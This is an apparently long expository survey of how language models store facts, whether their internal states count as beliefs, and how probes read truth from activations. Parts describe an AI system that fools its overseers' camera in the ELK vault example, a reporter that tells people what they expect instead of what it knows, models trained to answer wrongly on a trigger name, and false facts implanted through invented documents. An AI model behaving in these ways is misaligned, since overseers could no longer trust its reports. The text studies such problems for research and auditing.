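ROME's success seemed to confirm that causal tracing had found where the facts were stored. If so, edits to a fact should work best in the layers where the effect measured by tracing is strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly.

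Edits did not work better where tracing showed a larger effect. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result explained another 0.1%. ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible change at every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers.

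Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others, so a successful edit doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact during processing, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer. The researchers also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, training the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success.

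A successful edit is therefore no evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. The results are still compatible with the weaker claim that middle feed-forward layers usually take part in recalling facts about a subject. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact. Hase and colleagues studied only short English prompts and models with up to 6 billion weights, so larger models might behave differently.

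Later research has moved towards explanations that involve several parts of the network. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Yao and colleagues (2024), describes one such explanation of how a model completes "The capital of Ireland is". Feed-forward layers first add information about Ireland to the vector for "Ireland". The relation "capital of" then reaches the last token, where attention in later layers extracts "Dublin". If this is right, no single matrix contains the fact, which depends on several parts of the network acting in sequence.

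### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who learns that Vienna is the capital of Austria can usually name the capital when given the country, and the country when given the capital. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often learn only one direction. They invented celebrities and trained existing models further on sentences about them. Some sentences put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and others put the description first. A small version of GPT-3 trained with the description first gave the right name for a description 96.7% of the time, but the right description for a name only 0.1% of the time. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) recounts that, in the reverse direction, the right answer was no more probable than a random one.

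The effect was milder for real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The models could reverse a statement that appeared in the prompt, so the difficulty is with facts stored in the weights, not facts present in the activations.

A fair test has to use the correct inverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names in a sentence does not always produce its inverse. The inverse of "Vienna is the capital of Austria" is "Austria has Vienna as its capital". A model that concluded "Austria is the capital of Vienna" would be making a different mistake.

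One explanation is that next-token training rewards a model for predicting the second name from the first, but not the first from the second. *DiffER* (2026) relates this to feed-forward layers, in which a key retrieves a value but not the reverse. ROME's edits are also one-directional. After moving the Space Needle to Paris, an editor needs a second edit to change the model's answer about Seattle's landmarks. The training method clearly matters, since *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, and 0% for Meta's Llama, which learns by predicting the next token.

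More text may not solve the problem, because most facts appear rarely and may never appear in both orders. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models became much better at answering reversed questions. But Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found little evidence that such remedies give a model a single representation of a fact. Their models seemed to store the two directions separately. A model can therefore answer both questions about Vienna without having one stored item that corresponds to the proposition.

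These recent experiments use models that researchers can train themselves, so the results do not show how often the latest commercial models fail. The commercial models have probably seen most famous facts in both orders, and they can list candidates in a chain of thought before answering, so obscure facts would test them better.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

Doyle's truth maintenance system records which conclusions depend on which beliefs, so it can find the affected conclusions when it removes a belief. Someone editing a network's weights has no such records to follow. Fierro and colleagues note that if someone edits a model so that the footballer Lionel Messi plays for a different team, the league he plays in and the country he lives in should change too. Researchers call these further changes ripple effects.

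Zexuan Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, tested edited models with questions that require a chain of two to four facts. For example, after an edit that changes who the British prime minister is, the model should also change its answer about who the prime minister is married to. GPT-J recalled about 91% of the facts inserted with ROME, but answered only about 8% of the chained questions correctly, down from about 43% before any edits. Roi Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, found similar failures in a test of 5,000 edits. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than changing the weights.

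Edited models also generate false claims that fit the new fact. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to describe Pierre Curie as a medical researcher, the model generated text saying that he invented the first vaccine.

More recent work casts doubt on whether the edits work. Wanli Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, noticed that earlier tests gave the model the correct beginning of an answer while it produced the rest. When models of 7 to 8 billion weights had to write the whole answer unaided, the success rate fell from about 96% to 38.5%. Outsiders cannot run such tests on leading commercial models, because the companies do not release the weights.

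### How much the weights can hold

To measure how much a model has stored, researchers need training data whose information content they know. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024) used biographies of invented people and drew each detail at random from a fixed list. A birthplace drawn from 200 cities contains log₂ 200, or about 7.6, bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. All the details about one person, apart from the name, came to 47.6 bits.

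After training, they used the model's probabilities to calculate how many of these bits it had learned. If the model gives the right birthplace a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored about 6.6 of the 7.6 bits. They then trained models of various sizes on more and more people to see where the total stopped growing. The total levelled off at about 2 bits per weight when the model had seen each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per weight when it had seen each fact 100 times. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights could store 14 billion bits, which they estimated to be more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

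In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random sequences. These contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. If someone needs 100 bits to write down a sequence without the model but only 30 with it, the model has stored 70 bits. As the training data grew, the total stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights from 16 bits to 32 raised this only slightly.

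One figure measures facts spread over many sentences and the other measures exact sequences, so the two do not conflict. Both come from models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and applying them to the larger models assumes that capacity keeps growing in proportion to size.

### What an auditor can learn from the weights

An auditor can use a model's capacity to rule out that it memorised all of its training text. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights can hold about 3 gigabytes, while a training text of a trillion words takes up several thousand gigabytes. The auditor cannot tell from this calculation which parts the model did memorise.

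An auditor can also detect some kinds of tampering. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how to use the rank-one form of a ROME edit to identify the edited layer, and how to infer the edited relation from the altered matrix. A developer can implant a fact through further training without leaving that kind of mark.

No known method turns the weights into a complete list of the facts they hold. Studying the keys reveals topics and phrases, and even that requires running text through the model. To find out whether a model holds a particular fact, an auditor has to query it. A wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing, since the model might have answered correctly if the question had been worded differently or reversed.

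The weights also don't record where a fact came from. MYCIN could trace a fact to a doctor's answer, but training adjusts the same weights for millions of documents without recording which document contributed what. The formula for ROME is the same whether the new fact is true or false. (Researchers use probes to study the separate question of whether activations differ between true and false statements.) To find out whether the Space Needle is in Seattle, the auditor has to check something other than the weights.

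## What would make a model's internal state a belief

After a successful ROME edit, a model completes "The Space Needle is in" with "Paris". An engineer can check that one matrix and the model's answer have both changed. Whether the model now believes that the Space Needle is in Paris depends on what a belief is, which philosophers disagree about.

### Three theories of belief

Interpretationism, which Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson made prominent, holds that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour. An observer has to ascribe the two together. Taking an umbrella is evidence that a woman believes it will rain, but only if she also wants to stay dry. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that the system's internal states do not directly matter on this view. A model has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is organised enough for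 one set of them to explain it. Newell's knowledge level is a closely related idea.

One doubt about ascribing goals to language models is that they only produce text. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a person who could act only by writing would still have beliefs, and that many models now operate web browsers and code editors. They think the way models play economic games suggests but does not establish that models plan.

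Dispositionalism holds that a system believes a proposition if it is disposed to behave as if the proposition were true. A model that believes Vienna is the capital of Austria must do more than complete that sentence. If asked to address a letter to the Austrian chancellor, it should write "Vienna", and it should object to a travel guide that calls Graz the capital. A model may have only some of these dispositions. Elazar and colleagues, for example, found that BERT-large's answers changed with the wording of the prompt. A dispositionalist can say that such a model only partly has the belief.

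Representationalism, whose best-known defender was Jerry Fodor, holds that a believer has an internal state that represents what is believed and helps to produce behaviour in the way beliefs do. On this theory, a model that answers correctly has a belief only if it also carries the information in its activations and uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet these conditions and some stricter ones. For example, the relations between colour words inside models trained only on text partly match people's judgements of which colours look alike. They conclude that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models believe anything, since nearly every theory of belief also requires stable dispositions to act.

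Whether a model counts as having a belief can depend on the theory. If thousands of unrelated rules happened to produce consistent answers about Vienna, an interpretationist could say the model had the belief, while a representationalist could deny it. If the activations encoded the right city but the model's behaviour was chaotic, the interpretationist would deny the belief, though the representationalist could accept it.

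### The argument from next-word prediction

Some sceptics think no experiment is needed. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare-bones language model doesn't really know anything, because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". Written out in full, the argument is:

1. At a fundamental level, a language model only predicts sequences of tokens.
2. A system that only predicts sequences does not keep track of what is true.
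3. A system that does not keep track of what is true has no knowledge or beliefs.
4. Therefore, a language model has no knowledge or beliefs.

Shanahan's sentence contains the first premise and the conclusion, and the argument needs something like the other two premises to connect them. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, dispute the second premise. They say it relies on inferring how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is, which is close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Tracking the truth may be a good way to predict text. For example, getting the physics right helps in predicting the next line of a physics textbook.

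A sceptic could answer that the first premise is about what the model does, whatever its training rewarded. But "only predicts" is then ambiguous. It could mean that every output is a set of probabilities for the next token, which is true but leaves open how the model computes them. It could also mean that the model relies only on which words tend to occur together. That reading makes the second premise plausible, but the first premise then needs evidence.

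Training a model on prediction can produce a representation of something that the text never describes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or any description of the board. A probe, a small separate model that reads information from activations, could then classify each square as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. Other researchers have suggested that the Othello model chooses its moves with thousands of narrow rules, which makes it look less like the model is reasoning about a board.

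The reply shows only that next-word training does not rule out beliefs, and Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that it shows any model has them.

### Four standards for a belief-like representation

Economists can find out what people believe by paying for accurate forecasts. Under the Brier score, someone who announces a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² dollars if it does not. A person who is 60% confident earns 76 cents on average by announcing 0.6, but only 67 cents by announcing 0.9. People therefore earn the most on average by announcing the probability they actually believe. A language model cannot receive the money and might not care about it, but researchers can read and alter every activation in a model, which nobody can do with a human brain.

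Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network. They propose four standards for an internal representation and the method used to read it, usually a probe. A representation can meet each standard more or less fully.

Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs, such as where Paris is. Otherwise the supposed beliefs could not help to explain why the model performs so well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a developer could fill the training data with falsehoods, but accuracy is much easier to test. The weakness of the test is that it has to use settled questions. On those, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, and a probe that detected one of these instead would score just as well. (Some accurate probes failed once researchers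 added "not" to the statements.)

Coherence requires the readings to fit together. If the probe reads "Paris is in France" as true, it should read "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also work on longer sentences that combine several claims. Without coherence, nobody could say which of two conflicting readings was the model's view. Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but if "even" has a probability of 30%, "odd" should have 70%. Because the test doesn't depend on the truth, coherence alone cannot identify belief. A representation of what is true in a coherent novel would also pass.

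Uniformity requires a single method of reading a model's internal states to work across subjects such as cities, numbers and plants. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement, because without it researchers could not read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know. They accept that a model might track the truth differently for each subject, and that it would still have beliefs in some sense. Uniformity also isn't enough to make a representation a belief, since a representation of whether a sentence is in the past tense could be just as uniform.

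Use requires the model to rely on the representation as a believer relies on a belief. Suppose a model advises someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. If researchers shift the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, the model should start to recommend the newspaper. If its advice stays the same, the model was probably not using the representation. But models also use many representations that are not beliefs. For example, altering the one that marks "people" as plural should make the model continue with "is" instead of "are". Use is also hard to test, because the right effect depends on what the system is trying to do. An honest system and a deceptive one benefit equally from true beliefs but produce different text.

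Together the standards exclude most of these false candidates. The novel, tense and plural marking all fail on accuracy. The property of being true and easy to verify fails on coherence if the test includes obscure questions, since neither "the number of stars is even" nor "the number of stars is odd" is easy to verify. Herrmann and Levinstein do not claim that any known representation meets all four standards, and they think that if none does, ascribing beliefs to models would not be very useful.

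### Whether choices match stated probabilities

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested coherence and use through behavior, by checking whether a model's decisions agree with its forecasts. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment had produced the higher result. For each case, they used three prompts to ask for a likelihood and 13 to ask for a decision.

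If the model has a belief about a case, one number should account for all 16 responses. Smolin and Wilder called this number z, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and modelled each yes-or-no decision as

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β · logit(z)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). α and β are fixed for each prompt, so only z changes from one patient to the next. They required β to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. They then estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the rest.

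For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models were much less predictable.

Smolin and Wilder also consider a model that gives an event a 60% probability but refuses a bet on it at 2:1. The model would win two points if the event happens and lose one if it does not, so the bet's expected value is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. A bet that wins r points or loses one is worth taking when the probability is above 1/(r + 1), which is 33.3% here. A bettor who cares only about expected points and refuses this bet must therefore give the event a probability below 33.3%, which contradicts the forecast.

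The model could still have a belief despite this refusal. It may be averse to risk, or its bets may reflect its belief on a different scale than its forecasts do. If it accepted such bets whenever it stated a probability above 70%, and refused them otherwise, its bets would still depend on the same quantity as its forecasts. If its bets bore no relation to its forecasts, no single belief could explain both.

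To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers gave each model the same decision in different wordings. One prompt told it to say yes above a probability of 33.3%, another said that missing a real case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered the 2:1 bet. Weaker models applied different thresholds to these equivalent prompts, and often needed a higher probability before they would bet. Their choices still rose and fell with z, so Smolin and Wilder suggest that the weaker models have degrees of belief that don't translate reliably into numbers. Wording had little effect on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra.

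An interpretationist can take this as good evidence that the strongest models have beliefs about these cases, but a representationalist can't, because the number z comes from a statistical model of the outputs and may not correspond to anything in the activations. It might also measure something other than belief, such as what the model predicts a typical doctor would conclude. The experiments covered only one-off decisions about questions with two possible answers.

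### Answers that give way under pressure

A belief also ought to survive some opposition. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They then asked the questions again after showing the model fabricated responses from other AI agents, all confidently giving the same plausible but wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, the model had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but it named Jacob Palis after seeing the other agents' supposed responses do so.

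Xu and colleagues suspected that the model had memorised some answers in isolation. They wrote about eight related questions for each fact and combined the results into a score:

score = p(target) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Each p is the share of attempts in which the model answered that question correctly. If a model always gets the main question right and has a p of 0.9 on each of three related questions, its overall score is 0.9. If the related questions instead have p values of 1, 1 and 0.1, the overall score falls to about 0.46, although the model's answer to the main question is just as consistent.

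In a larger experiment with milder interference, the score predicted which answers would hold up. Among facts that Qwen3 had answered with perfect consistency, accuracy under peer pressure fell to 82.4% for the top 35% by score and 70.8% for the bottom 35%. With more opposing voices, accuracy for a low-scoring group fell to about 60%, so the pilot's 33.8% is an extreme result. The high-scoring facts also tended to be better known and easier, which may explain part of the difference.

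A model that gives way to a crowd may still have had a belief. Many people in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s gave plainly wrong answers after hearing others do so. Agreement among several sources is normally evidence, so a reasonable believer might change her mind about an obscure vice-president. The model could also have kept its original belief while giving the group's answer.

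Abandoning a claim is harder to excuse when the model has been offered no evidence against it. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) chose five propositions that people rarely reconsider, including that 2 + 2 = 4 and that the Earth is not flat. They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026 by appealing to friendship and raising general doubts about whether a model can know anything. Some of the earlier models accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after agreeing that friends should trust each other.

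The newer models often resisted for longer, but Sokol and colleagues still found conversations in which models reversed or suspended their commitments. They take this as evidence that the five propositions are not core beliefs for these models, where a core belief is one so central that a believer protects it even when she cannot answer a challenge. Because the researchers searched for conversations that would make the models give way, the results do not show how often an ordinary user would succeed. The models may also still protect such propositions better than minor ones.

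### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can control where a belief comes from by implanting it. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 70B false facts by putting a persuasive description in the prompt, editing the weights directly with a newer method than ROME, or training the model further on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the fact for granted. The 24 facts ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

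The researchers measured what they called belief depth by checking whether the model applied the fact in other tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its activations resembled those for facts it had learned normally. One false fact was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F rather than 350°F. To see whether the model applied it, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, write safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last.

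Direct editing did poorly on these tasks. Prompting and training on documents both worked well, except on the most absurd facts. When told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued against the fact for four turns, the prompted model often abandoned the fact, while the trained model usually defended it. In a separate test on six facts, letting a reasoning model think for longer before answering made little difference.

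Prompting therefore produced something more like playing along than believing. A person who agrees to argue for a false claim will also use it consistently until someone asks what she really thinks. Testing only whether the model used the fact would have missed the difference.

Even training on documents did not always produce consistent behaviour. The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A dispositionalist could call this a partial belief, and an interpretationist would struggle to find one set of beliefs that explained both responses.

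The results from activations were also mixed. Ordinary truth probes classified most falsehoods implanted by prompting or training as true, and the correct facts they replaced as false. In a smaller model, Slocum and colleagues then trained probes specifically to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all of those in the most plausible group, which concerned events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events. A difference in activations does not prove that the model disbelieved the falsehoods, because the invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probes may have detected a trace of that.

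### The weights, the character or the conversation

People who say that "the model" believes something might mean the weights, one particular conversation, or the assistant character that post-training produces. Goldstein and Levinstein connect the first two with the older distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief. A woman who is asleep still has the dispositional belief that Vienna is the capital of Austria, and the belief becomes occurrent when she wakes and thinks about it. In a language model, the weights would store dispositional representations, and the activations would be occurrent ones.

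The philosopher Grace Helton argues that anyone with a belief ought to change it in response to strong evidence against it, and that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. A system that cannot respond to evidence in this way therefore has no beliefs. A model's weights do not change after training, whatever evidence a user provides. But a model can take account of new evidence within a conversation, so Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that, on Helton's premises, it could have occurrent beliefs during the conversation even if its weights held none.

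Smolin and Wilder measured how much conversations with the same weights differ. They had each of two models write several chains of thought about the same case, such as whether a certain player was the werewolf. From the end of each chain, they repeatedly asked for a probability. About half of the variation in answers about a given case came from differences between the chains. Responses from one chain still helped to predict decisions made after another, though usually less well than responses from the same chain. So the weights account for much of what a model appears to believe, but its reasoning can lead it to different conclusions on different occasions.

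Some philosophers, including David Chalmers, have discussed a candidate between the two, the model while it has a particular persona. If a user asks an assistant to play a medieval astronomer, it may write that the Sun goes round the Earth. It would be odd to attribute that belief to the weights, which also produce the modern answer, and the assistant would normally drop the claim when the role-play ended. Smolin and Wilder did not test personas, but their method could be extended to do so. If responses given in one persona predicted decisions in other conversations with the same persona, but not with different ones, that would be a good reason to attribute the belief to the character.

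## Reading what a model holds true from its activations

A model that names Salzburg as Austria's capital because the user guessed it may still represent the correct answer in its activations. To find out, researchers train probes, which take a model's activations as input and estimate whether a statement is true. With a reliable probe, an auditor could compare a model's output with what the model holds true. But a probe can also be accurate because it detects something that merely correlates with truth in its training examples.

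### How a linear probe works

Researchers collect statements whose truth they know, such as "Vienna is the capital of Austria" and "Graz is the capital of Austria", and run each one through the model. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the last token, where attention can bring together information from the whole statement. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, use this formula for a linear probe:

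p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h is the vector of activations for a statement, μ is the average vector over the training statements, and w holds one weight for each number in h. The function σ turns the weighted sum into a probability. Training adjusts w, but not the language model, until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0.

A real model's vectors have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let μ = (2, 1) and w = (2, −1). If the statement about Vienna gives h = (3, 0.5), then h − μ = (1, −0.5), the weighted sum is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. If the statement about Graz gives h = (1, 1.5), the sum is −2.5 and the probability is 0.08.

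The researchers then test the probe on statements left out of its training. A common score is the AUROC, the chance that a random true statement gets a higher value than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. A score near 0 means the probe separates the two kinds of statement well but gives the higher values to the false ones.

Small details of a test can affect a probe's score. If one sentence ends with "Vienna" and another with "Graz", a probe that reads the final token can respond to the word itself instead of the sentence's truth. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, found that without a final full stop, the average score across six small models was 0.534 before the first layer. With a full stop, both sentences end in the same token, and the score at that stage is exactly 0.5, which is chance.

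### What happens when someone adds "not"

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt a published probe, a small nonlinear neural network, for Meta's LLaMA 30B. Versions of the probe trained on other subjects, such as animals, cities and companies, correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts.

Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes' accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing, since about half of the negated statements were true. A probe that completely ignored "not" would have been right about 18% of the time, so these probes may have partly ignored it. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

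The probes had probably learned a feature that correlated with truth in the training statements. This feature might have been whether the words in a statement often appear together. "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" often do, with or without "not".

### Truth directions and their limits

The weights w also define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far a statement's activations lie along it. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements along such a direction. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. A direction calculated from statements about one subject often separated true from false statements about others, and adding it to a model's activations could make the model treat a false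 statement as true.

Negation complicates this picture. *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) proposed that truth occupies two dimensions rather than one, and reported 94% accuracy on simple statements with a classifier designed for this. Some algebra shows why a second dimension matters. Suppose that going from false to true shifts the activations by G + P for affirmative statements and by G − P for negated ones. G is the part of the shift that negation leaves alone, and P is the part that negation reverses. A probe that measures along G + P gives negated statements a shift of

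(G + P) · (G − P) = |G|² − |P|²

If G is longer than P, the probe also works on negated statements. If G and P are equally long, it does no better than guessing on them, and if P is longer, it classifies true ones as false and false ones as true. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, a direction Vicidomini found from affirmative statements scored 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones. The shared direction, G, scored 0.954 on the negated statements.

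Whether P or G is larger depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Poulis and colleagues found that P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation at layer 7, and G for about 10%. They were about equal at layer 12, where Bürger and colleagues had made their measurements, and G was larger by the middle layers. So in layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements tended to label true negated statements false and false ones true, but they classified negated statements well in later layers. Depth cannot be the whole explanation, however, because Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed in the last layers of an older model.

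Poulis and colleagues also tried tasks that require more than recalling a fact, such as judging whether exactly two cities on a list of five are in Germany. The truth of these statements, and of arithmetic equations, became readable only in later layers. Probes trained on simple facts generalised poorly to tasks where the model had to compute and keep intermediate results. Even an instruction to judge whether the statement was correct changed the direction that separated true statements from false ones. The uniformity standard for belief would require a single direction to work for every kind of statement, and none did in any of the four models tested, which had at most 9 billion weights.

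### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe on labelled statements requires people to know which statements are true. This is a serious limitation if the purpose is to learn something from the model that people do not know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the logical fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

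Their method, contrast-consistent search or CCS, takes a question such as "Is Vienna the capital of Austria?" and completes it once with "Yes" and once with "No". The researchers subtract the average activations for each ending, so that the words "Yes" and "No" themselves stand out less. A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises this loss, averaged over many questions:

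L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The squared bracket penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1. The other term penalises a probe for giving both versions a probability of 0.5, which favours neither. The table shows the loss on the Vienna question for four possible pairs of probabilities.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |
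| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5 − 0.5)² = 0 | 0.5² = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.9 − 0.1)² = 0.64 | 0.9² = 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | (0.2 − 0.1)² = 0.01 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.05 |

The first and last rows have the same loss although they give opposite answers. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but the loss does not determine which group is true. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

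Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models were unaffected, but one model's answers dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, while CCS on the same model stayed above 80%. CCS seemed to have found what the model held true regardless of its output.

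Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the feature is present, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it is absent. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero, its minimum. The proof does not show that training will find such probes.

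To see whether it does, they ran film reviews through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and asked whether each review was positive. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes had learned to detect perfectly which word had been added. In another version, the prompt described Alice, an expert everyone agrees with, and stated her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

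The consistency rule may have contributed little to the original success. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, a simpler method without it did 97% to 98% as well by taking the direction in which the paired activations differ most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes the problem as one of prominence. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference, between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent need not be truth. Better ways of removing distractions can deal with a random "Banana" but are less likely to help with Alice, because a model that tracks what she thinks represents her belief, which is very like a belief of its own.

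### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a general form of this difficulty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to people. One sequence might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may have to represent the theft to predict the video correctly, but the owner sees only a video of a diamond.

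The owner therefore trains a reporter, a model that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" The training examples must be cases where people are sure of the answer. A reporter could get all of these right as a direct translator, which finds whatever in the predictor's state represents the diamond's location and puts it into words. It could also get them right as a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude and gives that answer.

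When the picture is in front of the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is there. The training examples don't favour the translator, because the people were right in all of them.

More careful labelling helps only with tricks that people can detect. Preferring the simpler reporter might make matters worse, because a predictor could represent the world in terms so unlike ours that imitating human judgement might be simpler than translating them. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered a series of training strategies and described a possible case in which each one fails. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so we can't tell from their argument how often ordinary training would produce a translator.

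*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested a mild version of the problem. The researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes could usually recover the right answer from the activations, especially in the middle layers, even when the output was wrong. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew the right answers and had trained the errors in themselves, whereas in the vault nobody knows which examples the reporter gets wrong.

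### Facts that never reach the output

A model can also fail to state a fact it knows even when it wasn't trained to give wrong answers. In *Inside-Out* (2025), Zorik Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap by having a model rank possible answers to a question. They paired each correct answer with each incorrect one and defined the model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which it ranked the correct answer higher. For example, two correct wordings and three wrong answers make six pairs, so a model that ranks four of them properly scores 0.67.

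The measure of external knowledge scored each answer by the probability that the model gave to its words, and the measure of internal knowledge scored it with a linear probe on the activations. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, internal knowledge was on average 40% higher than external knowledge, which is the difference between, for example, 0.5 and 0.7. For some questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, but the model did not produce it once in 1,000 attempts.

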